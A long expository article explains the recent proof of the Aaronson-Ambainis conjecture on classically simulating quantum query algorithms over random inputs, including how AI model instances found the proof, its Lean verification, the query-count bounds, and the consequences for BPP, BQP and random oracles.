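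That bit must also influence p. When a flip changes the yes-or-no answer, either it moves p by more than some small amount θ, or both values of p lie within θ of the threshold t. The flip moves p by more than θ on at most a fraction Inf/θ² of the strings, where Inf is the bit's influence on p. For a suitable choice of t, the second case accounts for at most a fraction 4θ/σ of the strings, because the values of p can't cluster around every possible t.

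Setting θ = σ³/(32K²) limits the second case to half of the guaranteed influence. The first case must supply the other half, which gives

Inf ≥ σ⁸/(8,192·K⁶).

Since K is at most about 2.5d² and σ is at least the variance, some bit has influence at least a constant times Var⁸/d¹². This is the bound in the exposition by Blanc and colleagues. Turturean obtains the stronger bound Var^(5/2)/d⁶ by first averaging p over bits whose influence is too small to be useful, then adding up the inequality over all thresholds instead of choosing one.

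### Opposite corners and a determinant

The remaining step is to prove the inequality itself. Two strings form a boundary pair in direction i if they differ only in bit i and have different answers. The influence of bit i is the fraction of strings that belong to such a pair, so the aim is to show that small certificates imply many boundary pairs.

If a string x has the answer yes and a string y has the answer no, fixing the bits on which they agree and varying the others gives a smaller cube, called a subcube, with x and y at opposite corners. Each pair of strings spans exactly one subcube, so it is enough to study opposite corners and then average over all subcubes.

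Suppose first that x and y differ in every bit. From x, a walk flips the bits one after another, skipping any flip that would lead to a string with the answer no. One such walk starts from every yes string. Each step only swaps yes strings with one another, so different starting points lead to different endpoints. The number of walks that skip bit i equals the number of boundary pairs in direction i, so if the walks end far from the corners opposite their starting points, there are many boundary pairs.

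Certificates can guarantee this distance. The answer is yes at the endpoint z and no at y, so the bits where they differ have a total weight of at least 1 in y's certificate. If each of these bits has a weight of at most τ, there are at least 1/τ of them. The walk therefore has to flip all the bits that are heavy in y's certificate, meaning those with a weight above τ. Let τ be the sum, over all bits where x and y differ, of the product of each bit's weights in the two certificates. The heavy bits then have a total weight below 1 in x's certificate, so flipping any of them at x leaves the answer at yes. But the simple walk may already have flipped other bits, and flipping a heavy bit could then change the answer.

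Blanc and colleagues know of no way to repair the walk directly, so the proof considers all permutations of the yes strings at once. It assigns a variable aᵢ to each bit i and uses a matrix with a row and a column for each yes string. The entry in row x and column z is the product of the variables for the bits on which x and z agree. The determinant is a sum with one term per permutation, each with a plus or minus sign. In each term, the exponent of aᵢ is the number of yes strings in which the permutation does not flip bit i.

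For the two-bit OR function, the yes strings are 01, 10 and 11, and the determinant is

a₁a₂(1 − a₁²)(1 − a₂²).

Three of the six permutations contribute the term a₁a₂, two with a plus sign and one with a minus sign, so its net coefficient is 1. The term corresponds to one unflipped bit in each direction, which matches the boundary pairs 10–00 and 01–00.

The next step is to replace with 0 every entry that would leave a heavy bit unflipped. The new rows, multiplied by factors such as 1 − aᵢ², are combinations of the old ones, so the old and new determinants differ only by factors that equal 1 when all the variables are 0. Such factors can't affect the lowest terms, which are those that no other term divides. The new determinant therefore has the same lowest terms as the old one, and they come from permutations that flip every heavy bit.

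The same method limits the exponents. If bit i must flip wherever flipping it keeps the answer at yes, the exponent of aᵢ can't exceed the number of boundary pairs in direction i. The lowest terms don't depend on this requirement, so the limit applies to them for every bit. In the OR example, suppose bit 1 is heavy for the pair 11 and 00. The permutation that sends 11 to 01, 01 to 10 and 10 to 11 flips bit 1 where required and still leaves only one unflipped bit in each direction.

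Averaging over subcubes gives a lower bound on a weighted sum of the influences, and choosing the weights suitably turns this into a lower bound on the largest influence. The determinant argument proves that a suitable permutation exists but does not construct one, and Turturean lists a direct construction as an open problem.

### How the proof was found and checked

David Turturean chose the problem and built the research harness at Physical Superintelligence. The harness is software that coordinates many instances of an AI model. He identifies the model only as "a non-public Anthropic model", while Aaronson calls it an internal Claude model. Its instances searched the literature, proposed and tested ideas, and supervised one another. Aaronson doesn't know how much the harness contributed.

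The instances found a lemma that David Reimer had used to settle a question in probability theory, and set out to adapt related results to fractional certificates. Reimer's lemma provides permutations that flip the required bits, but without the limit on unflipped ones. The certificate-influence inequality was the first main statement the instances proposed. On the third day they had a complete proof, which guaranteed a bit with influence at least (Var/d)²². Summing over all thresholds lowered the exponent to 11, and averaging over the less useful bits lowered it to 7.

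Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, accepted all three versions. AI models also wrote the formal proof, according to project notes described in the Chinese news report *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (凤凰网, 2026). That doesn't weaken the check, because Lean tests every step regardless of who wrote it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture. The Lean proof covers the theorem about polynomials, and the step from that theorem to classical algorithms depends on Aaronson and Ambainis's much older proof.

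Human experts have also checked the argument. Jim Halverson of Physical Superintelligence audited it. Blanc and colleagues, who had proved one of the August results on parallel queries, worked through it and wrote a shorter version, with help from Anthropic's public models. Neither company paid them. In a message published by Physical Superintelligence, they wrote that the proof combines its ingredients "in a rather magical way". Aaronson hadn't yet understood the proof when he announced it on his blog, but he believed it because of the Lean check and the human readers. In 2019 there had been no Lean check, and he had missed the flaw when he read the paper himself.

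### A second proof

Huffstutler and colleagues, at Stony Brook University, work with the promise version of the conjecture, in which a fixed share of all strings is legal. They extend the problem to a total one by choosing answers for the illegal strings, and call this a completion. The hard part is choosing answers that a classical algorithm can find with few queries.

The proof starts with weights on the bits of each legal string, whose total is at most proportional to the square of the quantum query complexity. The distance from a legal string to any other string is the sum of the legal string's weights on the bits where the two differ. The completion outputs yes on every string within a cutoff distance of a legal yes string. For a suitable cutoff, it has small total influence and small fractional certificates at all legal strings.

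The classical algorithm then repeatedly reads an influential bit of the completion, much like the read-and-fix algorithm. Its query count grows at most as the sixth power of the quantum query count. To guarantee that an influential bit exists, Huffstutler and colleagues use a special case of Turturean's certificate-influence inequality, which they prove again with a determinant. Their paper is therefore a separate check on the central idea, but it still relies on that idea.

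They had spent four months on this approach with ChatGPT 5.6 and 6, and had found similar ideas but no substitute for that inequality. After Montanaro asked whether their argument also proved the statement about polynomials, they added a derivation. It shows that some bit has influence at least a constant times Var¹²/d¹², a weaker bound than Turturean's.

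## How many reads the imitation costs and where it can fail

For a quantum algorithm that makes 10 queries, with ε and δ both set to 0.1, the simulation theorem's limit of (4T)⁸/(ε¹⁴δ⁸) comes to 6.6 × 10³⁴ classical reads. Much of this comes from rounding the influence bound to a single exponent of 7. Putting Turturean's sharper bound, c·Var^(5/2)/d⁶, into the same argument gives a limit of about

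570,000·T⁷/(ε⁵·δ^3.5),

or 1.8 × 10²¹ reads for the same values. Two inequalities from other papers would improve the constant c eightfold, which still leaves 2.2 × 10²⁰ reads. A classical algorithm can always read the whole string instead, so even the lowest of these limits is informative only for strings that would fill about 28 million one-terabyte drives.

These limits hold for the worst possible polynomial, and the read-and-fix algorithm may stop much sooner on a particular one. But nobody has proved a general limit on the number of reads that is close to practical.

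For very small T, an exponential limit can even be the lower one. Before anyone had proved the conjecture, Escudero Gutiérrez, Saucedo and Palazuelos (2026), in *Optimal inequalities for completely bounded polynomials*, analysed a classical algorithm that reads every bit whose influence exceeds a certain threshold, all at once. Only a limited number of bits can exceed it, because the square roots of the influences have a bounded sum. For a T-query quantum algorithm, their inequalities work out to at most 4T⁴e^(4T)/(ε²δ) reads. With ε = δ = 0.1, the limits compare as follows:

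| Quantum queries, T | Exponential limit | Limit from the sharper influence bound | Limit with the exponent 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.6 × 10³² |
| 10 | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 6.6 × 10³⁴ |
| 20 | 3.5 × 10⁴³ | 2.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| 100 | 2.1 × 10¹⁸⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁸ | 6.6 × 10⁴² |

The sharper polynomial limit is lower than the exponential one from T = 8 onward. The theorem therefore rules out exponential growth in the number of classical reads, but it doesn't provide a practical classical substitute for a quantum computer.

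The second proof, by Huffstutler and colleagues, has smaller exponents. It concerns yes-or-no problems with a promise. Let Q be the quantum query complexity, c the share of all strings that satisfy the promise, and α the share of these legal strings on which the classical algorithm may be wrong. The limit is then a constant times

Q⁶/(αc)².

Huffstutler and colleagues write ε for α and δ for c, which makes their formula look more like the simulation theorem's than it is. The product αc is the share of all strings that are legal and get a wrong answer, which corresponds to δ in the simulation theorem. Their formula has no counterpart to the theorem's error ε, because the quantum algorithm accepts a legal string with probability at least two thirds or at most one third, and a rough estimate is enough to tell which. For Q = 10 and αc = 0.1 the formula gives 10⁸, but the paper doesn't specify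 the constant in front.

### Savings that survive on random strings

A polynomial limit still allows quantum computers to save many reads on random strings. Suppose a string consists of 2²⁰ blocks of 20 random bits, about 21 million bits, and the question is whether any block contains only 1s. Each block has a 2⁻²⁰ chance of being all 1s, so a string has one such block on average. The answer is yes for about 63 percent of strings, so an algorithm that always gives the same answer will often be wrong.

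A classical algorithm can read each block until it finds a 0, which takes two reads on average, so checking every block takes about 2.1 million reads. If the algorithm stops as soon as it finds a block of 1s, the average over all strings falls to 1.3 million reads.

No classical algorithm that is right on every string makes fewer reads on average. This follows from the 2005 theorem of O'Donnell, Saks and colleagues that the average number of reads is at least 4·Pr(yes)·Pr(no) divided by the largest influence. Flipping a bit changes the answer only if the other 19 bits in its block are 1 and no other block is all 1s, so each bit's influence is about 7.0 × 10⁻⁷. The average is therefore at least 4 × 0.63 × 0.37 / (7.0 × 10⁻⁷), or 1.3 million reads. A version of the inequality that Huffstutler and colleagues use shows that an algorithm that is wrong on a tenth of all strings still needs at least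 960,000 reads on average.

A quantum computer can use Grover's algorithm to search for a block that is all 1s. If there is exactly one, the search takes about 800 rounds, or π/4 times the square root of 2²⁰. In each round the algorithm queries the 20 bits of a block, in superposition over all blocks, and then queries them again to clear its workspace, for 40 queries per round and about 32,000 in total. Since the number of all-1 blocks isn't known beforehand, the algorithm needs several runs of different lengths, which multiplies the total by a small factor. The quantum computer needs tens of thousands of queries, compared with one to two million for a classical computer.

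With m blocks of log₂ m bits each, the number of classical reads grows like m and the number of quantum reads like √m·log m, so the quantum advantage grows with m and is nearly quadratic. This doesn't contradict the simulation theorem. For T = 32,000 and ε = δ = 0.1, even the theorem's sharper limit allows about 6 × 10⁴⁵ classical reads, far more than the 21 million bits in the string.

The majority question, whether most of the bits are 1, behaves similarly. In the worst case a quantum algorithm saves at most a constant factor, because the count may be almost exactly even. On random strings the number of 1s typically differs from N/2 by about √N, which is easier for a quantum algorithm to detect. Ambainis and de Wolf (2000) proved in *Average-Case Quantum Query Complexity* that a quantum algorithm needs at most about √N·(log N)² queries on average, while every classical algorithm needs a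 number proportional to N. Tolerating errors on some strings barely helps the classical algorithm either. If it reads 90 percent of the bits and answers with the majority of those, it is still wrong on about a tenth of all strings.

### Exceptional strings and rare promises

The theorem allows the classical algorithm to fail on a fraction δ of all strings. Because the algorithm is deterministic, it fails on the same strings every time, so running it again doesn't help. It also may not detect the failure. It can report that it reached its query limit, but if the acceptance probability on the given string is far from the mean, it outputs a wrong estimate that looks normal. Dividing δ by 100 multiplies the sharper query limit by ten million.

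Exceptional strings matter more when there is a promise, because all of them might be legal inputs. Suppose a fraction c of all strings satisfies the promise, and the classical algorithm should be right on all but a fraction α of these legal strings. Aaronson and Ambainis set δ = αc and ε = 1/7 in this case. Even if every exceptional string is legal, they then make up at most a fraction α of the legal strings. On the remaining legal strings, an estimate within 1/7 of the acceptance probability is accurate enough to tell yes from no.

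When the promise holds for half of all strings, this costs little extra. As the promise gets rarer, the limit rises quickly. The table shows how much it rises compared with a problem that has no promise:

| Share of strings that satisfy the promise | Turturean's sharper bound | Huffstutler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 11 times | 4 times |
| 1/1,000 | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ times | 1 million times |
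| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2.3 × 10¹⁰⁵ times | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ times |

Once the limit exceeds N, it no longer excludes anything. Ignoring constant factors, the second proof's limit reaches this point by the time c falls to 1/√N. For a string of a trillion bits, this means a promise that one string in a million satisfies. A far smaller fraction of strings satisfies the promises in Simon's problem and in the period-finding problem behind Shor's algorithm.

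Some dependence on c is unavoidable. Consider a promise that concerns only the first M bits of a long string. At least a 2⁻ᴹ share of all strings satisfy it, so log₂(1/c) is at most M. If the promise is that these M bits form a valid input to Simon's problem, the number of classical reads grows like a power of M, and hence at least like a power of log(1/c), while the number of quantum reads grows only like a power of log M. But a power of log(1/c) is much smaller than the power of 1/c in the existing proofs, so they may greatly overstate how many classical reads a rare promise requires.

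### Parallel queries and other restrictions

For quantum algorithms that make their queries in a few parallel rounds, the logarithm is enough. All queries in a round go out at once, so none of them can depend on another's result. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth*, proved in August 2026 that a classical algorithm can imitate T quantum queries made in r rounds with

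2^O(r²)·(T·log(1/δ)/ε)^O(r)

reads. For any fixed number of rounds, this is polynomial in T, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Making a promise rarer, from one half of all strings to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, raises log(1/c) by a factor of 100, and the limit by at most some fixed power of 100.

Their proof uses the quantum algorithm instead of its polynomial. It gives each position a query weight, the probability, summed over all queries, that a measurement just before a query would find the query at that position. The weights add up to T. In a single round, they don't depend on the string, because the algorithm hasn't read anything yet.

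Suppose a one-round quantum algorithm accepts at least a share s of all strings and rejects at least a share s, in both cases with probability at least two thirds. Blanc and colleagues proved that some position then has a weight of at least a constant divided by T·log(1/s). If every weight were smaller, changing only positions with little total weight could turn some accepted string into a rejected one. The quantum algorithm would hardly query those positions, so it couldn't respond so differently to the two strings. A classical algorithm therefore reads the heavy positions, which are few because the weights add up to T. After that, the acceptance probability is nearly constant on most strings.

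In later rounds the weights depend on what the algorithm has already read, and the argument's limit on the number of classical reads grows with each round. Once r grows faster than √T, the limit is no better than the old exponential one. Liu and Mutreja independently found a polynomial imitation for a single round and, according to Blanc and colleagues, later extended it to r rounds of T queries each, with T^O(4^r) classical reads. Turturean's theorem covers any number of rounds, and its number of reads grows as a fixed power of T but also as a power of 1/δ. An unproved conjecture by Blanc and colleagues would make the dependence on δ logarithmic for all quantum algorithms.

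Other restrictions on the quantum algorithm can greatly reduce the number of reads the imitation needs. Escudero Gutiérrez and colleagues consider algorithms that divide the input into T separate blocks and query each block once. A classical algorithm can estimate an amplitude of such an algorithm with a number of reads proportional to T²/(ε²δ), and can choose all the positions in advance. For T = 10 and ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives 100,000 reads before the constant factor.

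### When every answer has to be right

An exponential quantum speedup on random inputs does exist under a different definition of average query complexity. Ambainis and de Wolf count the average number of queries on a random string, but require the algorithm to be correct with probability at least two thirds on every string, including strings that almost never occur.

Their example is a version of Simon's problem without a promise. The input is a list of 2ⁿ numbers, each n bits long, and one query reads all n bits of a number. Each position in the list is also an n-bit string. The answer is yes if there is a nonzero n-bit string k, called a shift, such that any two positions that differ in exactly the bits where k has a 1 hold the same number.

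As in Simon's algorithm, the quantum algorithm queries all positions in superposition and then measures to get an n-bit string. If a shift k exists, the measured string always has an even number of 1s in the places where k has 1s. The algorithm repeats this 22n times. If no nonzero k fits all the measured strings, it answers no. Otherwise, it reads the entire list. On a random list, this happens with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. Since the list has 2ⁿ entries, reading it adds at most one query to the average, for a total of at most 22n + 1.

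The number of reads a classical algorithm needs grows at least as fast as 2^(n/2). Comparing the numbers at two positions tests only one possible shift, so m reads test at most m²/2 of the 2ⁿ − 1 shifts. For n = 50, the quantum algorithm makes at most 1,101 queries on average, while 2^(n/2) is about 34 million.

This doesn't conflict with the simulation theorem. As in the earlier variant of Simon's problem, always answering no is right on nearly every random input, since the probability that a random list has a shift is already below 2⁻⁵¹¹⁰ for n = 10. The simulation theorem allows the remaining errors, which Ambainis and de Wolf's definition forbids. The two results also measure the quantum algorithm differently. In the simulation theorem, T is the largest number of queries the algorithm ever makes, which here includes reading the whole list.

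Requiring a correct answer on every string can create large gaps between classical algorithms as well. Ambainis and de Wolf consider the problem of deciding whether at least a tenth of the bits in a string are 1s. A randomised algorithm needs only a constant number of reads on average, because a small sample is nearly always enough to decide. A deterministic algorithm that is never wrong must read at least N/10 bits on every string.

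### Other kinds of random input

Extending the simulation theorem to biased bits and to strings with a fixed share of 1s relies on tools that Girish and colleagues use to convert one kind of input into another.

Suppose, for example, that each bit is 1 with probability one quarter, the same distribution as the AND of two fair bits. A quantum algorithm can compute the AND with two queries and clear its workspace with two more, so T queries to biased bits become 4T queries to fair bits. Turturean's theorem then gives a classical imitation that reads fair bits. To run it on the original input, a new algorithm uses two prepared pairs of fair bits for each position, one for when the biased bit is 1 and one for when it is 0. Whenever the imitation would read a fair bit, the new algorithm reads the biased bit and looks up the matching pair. Girish and colleagues proved that some choice of pairs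 makes the algorithm at least as accurate as random pairs do on average.

For strings with a fixed share of 1s, the proof uses the fact that sparse random changes to the input barely affect a quantum algorithm that makes few queries. If each bit changes with probability at most γ, the acceptance probability of a T-query algorithm changes by at most 4T√γ on average. Turning a random string with exactly N/2 ones into a fully random string changes each bit with probability only about 0.4/√N. For a trillion bits and T = 10, the acceptance probability then changes by at most about 0.025 on average. If the string is so short that the change would be large, a classical algorithm can read all of it.

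A weaker type of quantum computer allows a cheap imitation for many more distributions. In the one-clean-qubit model, a single qubit starts in a known state and all the others start in random states. The computer therefore can't concentrate a query on a position of its choice, and flipping one input bit changes the acceptance probability by at most T/N. Shao (2026), in *A sensitivity-constrained polynomial method for DQC1 query complexity*, used this to construct a classical imitation with a number of reads proportional to

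(T²/ε²)·log(1/δ).

The imitation works whenever the bits are independent, even if each has its own bias, and also whenever every reordering of a string is equally likely. It doesn't need an influential bit, because no single bit has much effect on a one-clean-qubit computer's output. This also makes the model very limited. Shao shows that a one-clean-qubit computer needs a number of queries proportional to N to report the value of one chosen bit, which a classical computer can do with a single read.

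### Open exponents

Turturean doesn't expect his exponents to be final and lists the best possible ones as an open question. His bound has an exponent of 5/2 on the variance. No general bound can have one below 2, because the fraction of 1s in an N-bit string has variance 1/(4N) and influences of 1/N². The majority function shows that the bound must also depend on the degree, but it doesn't show how strongly.

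He asks whether some bit always has influence at least a constant times Var²/K², where K is the largest total weight among the function's fractional certificates. The certificate-influence inequality implies this bound for yes-or-no functions. If the bound held for all functions, every polynomial of degree d would have a bit with influence at least a constant times Var²/d⁴, and the read-and-fix algorithm would need on the order of T⁵/(ε⁴δ³) reads. For T = 10 and ε = δ = 0.1, that is 10¹² before the constant factor, so even this improvement might not make the imitation practical.

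For yes-or-no problems, the block-search example shows that the number of classical reads must sometimes grow nearly as fast as T², and Huffstutler and colleagues' proof shows that it never has to grow faster than T⁶ when the promise and the permitted share of wrong answers are fixed. The smallest power of T that always suffices is unknown.

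## What follows for running time and complexity classes

The limits so far cover only the number of bits the imitation reads. Between reads, the read-and-fix algorithm has to work out which bit to read next, which can take an extremely long time.

### Few reads, long computations

The influence of a bit is an average over all strings that match what the algorithm has read so far. For an input of 1,000 bits, the average covers 2^1000 strings before the first read. Working with the polynomial's terms instead doesn't help much, since the polynomial for a 10-query quantum algorithm on that input can have more than 10⁴¹ terms.

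A classical computer can estimate a bit's influence without averaging over every input. It samples random strings, flips the bit in each, and compares the quantum algorithm's acceptance probabilities before and after. But computing these probabilities requires simulating the quantum algorithm, and the best known general methods for that take exponential time. The input may also have too many bits to test one at a time.

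A quantum computer could be much faster on random bits without reading fewer of them. Suppose the input is a random 2,000-bit binary number, and the question is whether the second-to-last bit of its largest prime factor is 1. Quantum and classical computers can both read the whole number, but Shor's algorithm factors a typical number of this length far faster than any known classical method. The simulation theorem doesn't affect this advantage. The announcement from Turturean's company describes quantum computers as "at most polynomially faster on random inputs", which is proved for reads but not for time.

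### Complexity classes and oracles

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of n, the number of bits in its input. Complexity theorists sort decision problems into classes by what kind of computer solves them in polynomial time:

- P: a classical computer that never errs.
- BPP: a classical computer that can toss coins and errs with probability at most one third.
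- BQP: a quantum computer that errs with probability at most one third.
- P^#P: a classical computer with a subroutine that counts, in a single step, how many inputs a given polynomial-time program accepts.

In the order P, BPP, BQP, P^#P, each class contains the ones before it. Communications of the ACM notes that Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani defined BQP in close analogy to BPP. They also showed that a computer with the counting subroutine can add up a quantum computer's amplitudes. Nobody has proved that any two of the four classes differ. A proof that BQP is larger than BPP would also prove P ≠ P^#P, because all four classes are the same if P = P^#P.

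Researchers therefore look for indirect evidence. Aaronson explains the reasoning for a related question about BQP in *The relativized BQP vs. PH problem (1993-2018)*. When a separation would also imply P ≠ PSPACE (PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory), the best one can hope for is a separation relative to an oracle. An oracle is an endless string of bits that an algorithm can query in addition to reading its n-bit input. In polynomial time, the algorithm can write down a position with polynomially many digits, so it can reach any of exponentially many bits of the oracle, but it can read only polynomially many of them. This lets researchers prove limits on running time by proving limits on queries.

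Bernstein and Vazirani constructed an oracle relative to which BQP is larger than BPP. But a result that holds relative to a specially built oracle can be false without one. Without an oracle, every BQP problem has an interactive proof, which means that a fast classical computer can check the answer by questioning a powerful but untrusted prover. Tal (2026), in *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize*, constructed an oracle relative to which some BQP problems have no such proof.

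A random oracle, with every bit set by a fair coin, seems a more neutral test. In 1998 Fortnow and Rogers asked whether BQP is larger than BPP relative to a random oracle. Aaronson describes the aim as separating the two classes without first having to separate P from PSPACE "or whatever in the real world".

For the class NP, random oracles do make this possible. NP contains the problems for which a yes answer has a short proof that a classical computer can check in polynomial time. Charles Bennett and John Gill proved in 1981 that P ≠ NP relative to a random oracle, although nobody has proved it without an oracle. The block-search question from the previous section shows how. Each n-bit input picks out a stretch of the oracle with 2ⁿ blocks of n bits each, and the question is whether any block is all 1s. If one is, its position is a short proof that takes n reads to check. Finding such a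 block takes a number of classical reads proportional to 2ⁿ.

A quantum computer needs about 2^(n/2) queries for the same search, so this question isn't in BQP either. Separating BQP from BPP in the same way would require a yes-or-no question about random bits that a quantum computer can answer with superpolynomially fewer queries than a classical one. The simulation theorem rules out such a gap for questions that are hard on a substantial share of random strings.

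But as Blanc and colleagues point out, a classical algorithm that imitates a quantum one with few queries may not run in polynomial time, so its existence doesn't by itself make BPP and BQP equal relative to a random oracle. In the factoring example, the n-bit input could pick out n bits of the oracle as the number to factor. The problem would be in BQP relative to the oracle. A classical computer could read the number but might be unable to factor it quickly.

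### If counting were easy

Aaronson and Ambainis therefore added an assumption about time, that P = P^#P. They showed that if this and their conjecture both hold, then with probability 1 over the choice of a random oracle, polynomial-time classical algorithms solve every BQP problem with that oracle on most inputs. Turturean's proof removes the need to assume the conjecture.

The argument starts with a quantum algorithm that solves some problem using an oracle A. For each n-bit input x, its acceptance probability depends only on a finite part of A, with exponentially many bits. It is a polynomial in those bits, and its degree is at most a fixed power of n. The read-and-fix algorithm can then estimate it with an error of at most 1/10 on all but a fraction 1/n³ of the possible oracles. If the quantum algorithm makes n queries, the sharper limit from the previous section allows about

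5.7 × 10¹⁰·n^17.5

reads, which is enormous but still polynomial in n.

The next step is to choose those reads in polynomial time. The counting subroutine can compute any coefficient of the polynomial, by the same method that places BQP inside P^#P. It can also compute the mean, the variance and the influence of any given bit, because these are all sums. Finding an influential bit is harder because there are exponentially many bits, but the subroutine can check any candidate, so the search is an NP problem with access to the subroutine. If P = P^#P, a classical computer can do the counting in polynomial time, and also the search, because P^#P contains NP.

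So far, the imitation works for each input on most oracles, but the theorem requires it to work for a typical oracle on most inputs. In a table with a row for each n-bit input and a column for each possible oracle, we call a cell bad if the estimate is off by more than 1/10. At most a fraction 1/n³ of the cells in any row are bad, so the same bound holds for the whole table. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction 1/n² of the columns are bad in more than a fraction 1/n of their cells.

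The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … over all lengths n is finite. The Borel-Cantelli lemma then implies that, for a random oracle, the share of bad inputs almost surely exceeds the allowed limit at only finitely many lengths. The classical algorithm can have the answers for those lengths built in. At every other length, it errs on at most 1/n of the inputs.

Without their conjecture, Aaronson and Ambainis could prove such a result only for quantum algorithms that make on the order of log n queries, because the older classical simulation needed exponentially many reads. Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich had earlier proved a similar theorem about problems whose yes and no answers both have short proofs. They showed that if P = NP, such problems with a random oracle are easy on most inputs, for infinitely many input lengths.

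Aaronson and Ambainis write AvgP for the class of problems that a polynomial-time classical algorithm solves on all but a vanishing fraction of inputs. Blanc and colleagues call the same class HeurP because many authors reserve AvgP for algorithms that never give a wrong answer. Proving that BQP contains a problem outside this class relative to a random oracle would also prove P ≠ P^#P.

Proving P ≠ P^#P would be a major result, although the statement is weaker than P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic proved a related algebraic statement, VP ≠ VNP, in November 2026. That result doesn't settle whether P equals P^#P, because it limits only methods that build up a formula by addition and multiplication, and an ordinary algorithm can also work on the individual digits of numbers.

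### If quantum computers were easy to simulate

Blanc and colleagues obtain nearly the same conclusion from a weaker assumption, PromiseBPP = PromiseBQP. This means that randomised classical computers can solve in polynomial time every decision problem, with or without a promise on its inputs, that quantum computers can. The assumption would follow from P = P^#P, but it could hold even if counting is hard. A quantum advantage on most inputs relative to a random oracle would therefore prove PromiseBPP ≠ PromiseBQP, a stronger result than P ≠ P^#P.

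The improvement comes from having the classical algorithm look for positions with a large query weight instead of a large influence, as in the proof for parallel queries. A bit that the quantum algorithm hardly queries can't have much influence, so Turturean's theorem guarantees a position with substantial average weight as long as the acceptance probability varies enough. The weights add up to at most T, and reading a position lowers the expected total by that position's weight. This limits the number of reads for much the same reason as in the read-and-fix algorithm.

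Heavy positions are easier to find than influential bits because a quantum computer can estimate the weight of many positions at once. It runs the algorithm up to a given query and measures whether that query falls in a chosen interval. The interval's total weight is the sum, over all queries, of the probability that the query falls in it.

A classical search can start with the whole range of positions, then repeatedly halve the remaining intervals and discard those whose weight is too small. Suppose T = 10, the oracle has 2^100 relevant bits and a position counts as heavy if its weight is at least 0.01. At most 1,000 separate intervals can have that much weight. Ignoring estimation errors, 100 rounds of halving take at most 200,000 estimates, although there are about 10³⁰ positions.

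Each estimate is an average over all random oracles, but the computer doesn't have to generate a whole oracle. The probabilities are polynomials of degree at most 2T, so their averages stay the same as long as any 2T of the oracle's bits are independent. A short random seed can produce such bits, so the task becomes estimating the acceptance probability of a quantum circuit with no oracle. If PromiseBPP = PromiseBQP, a classical computer can do this in polynomial time.

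This classical algorithm is randomized, but HeurP requires a deterministic algorithm. An argument of Bennett and Gill removes this difference relative to a random oracle, because the algorithm can take its random bits from the oracle.

### The converse and the remaining gap

In the other direction, a quantum advantage without an oracle always carries over to a random oracle. The quantum algorithm can ignore the oracle, and Bennett and Gill's method shows that the oracle doesn't help the classical algorithm.

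A problem that is hard for classical computers without an oracle can't become easy for them with a substantial share of random oracles. Otherwise, because there are only countably many algorithms, a single fast one would solve the problem with some positive share of oracles. For some finite string of bits, it would then work with at least 90 percent of the oracles that start with that string. We could build the string into the algorithm and toss a coin whenever it queries a new bit beyond the string. For every input, the algorithm would still be right with probability at least 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, and a majority vote over many runs would make it reliable. It would therefore solve the problem quickly without an oracle, so the problem wouldn't be hard.

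The two directions don't quite meet, as the table shows:

| Starting point | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PromiseBPP ≠ PromiseBQP without an oracle | They also differ relative to a random oracle | Proved |
| BQP is not contained in HeurP relative to a random oracle | PromiseBPP ≠ PromiseBQP without an oracle | Proved |
| PromiseBPP ≠ PromiseBQP relative to a random oracle | They also differ without an oracle | Would follow from a conjecture by Blanc and colleagues |

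One reason is that the second row concerns most inputs, while BPP and BQP require a correct answer on all of them. For n = 100, a fraction 1/n of the inputs is still about 10²⁸. Relative to a random oracle, a quantum advantage could exist on such rare inputs even if PromiseBPP = PromiseBQP.

The other reason is the difference between promise classes and ordinary ones. The proof has to estimate the acceptance probabilities of arbitrary quantum circuits. The corresponding decision problem is to tell whether a given circuit accepts with probability at least two thirds or at most one third, given a promise that one of these is true. A fast classical algorithm for this problem would give one for every problem in PromiseBQP. Nobody knows of a problem in BQP itself with this property. A separation relative to a random oracle would therefore prove PromiseBPP ≠ PromiseBQP but might leave open whether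 BPP = BQP.

The third row requires the imitation to work on all inputs at once. Blanc and colleagues would let it fail with probability at most 5⁻ⁿ on each n-bit input. There are 2ⁿ inputs of length n, so the failure probabilities over all lengths add up to at most 2/5 + 4/25 + 8/125 + …, or 2/3. At least a third of all oracles would then cause no failure, and a general law about random sequences implies that this share is in fact 1. But with δ = 5⁻ⁿ, the factor 1/δ^3.5 in the sharper limit grows like 280ⁿ, which is exponential. The unproved conjecture would replace the power of 1/δ with a power of log(1/δ), which is polynomial in n.

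For quantum circuits with few successive layers of operations, the imitation already depends only on log(1/δ), and Blanc and colleagues proved a full equivalence. It covers circuits whose number of layers grows at most like a power of log n, and randomised classical algorithms that take quasi-polynomial time, meaning n raised to a power of log n. Relative to a random oracle, these circuits can solve promise problems that the classical algorithms cannot if and only if they can also do so without the oracle. Richard Cleve and John Watrous showed that circuits this shallow can still carry out the quantum part of Shor's algorithm.

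Bennett and Gill suggested in 1981 that the relationships between complexity classes are generally the same with a random oracle as without one. Other researchers soon disproved this as a general rule. According to Blanc and colleagues, their equivalences are the first for natural open questions about complexity classes.

### What remains of Fortnow and Rogers's question

These theorems are compatible with quantum computers having an exponential advantage in time. If factoring is hard for classical computers, it stays hard for them relative to a random oracle, and Shor's algorithm still works. The theorems show that, for decision problems, access to random data doesn't make such an advantage easier to prove, unless the advantage is confined to rare inputs.

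Aaronson considers Fortnow and Rogers's question answered, while Blanc and colleagues describe it as open. Aaronson takes the question to be whether one can separate the classes relative to a random oracle without proving something comparable in the real world. The answer is no for separations that hold on more than a vanishing share of inputs.

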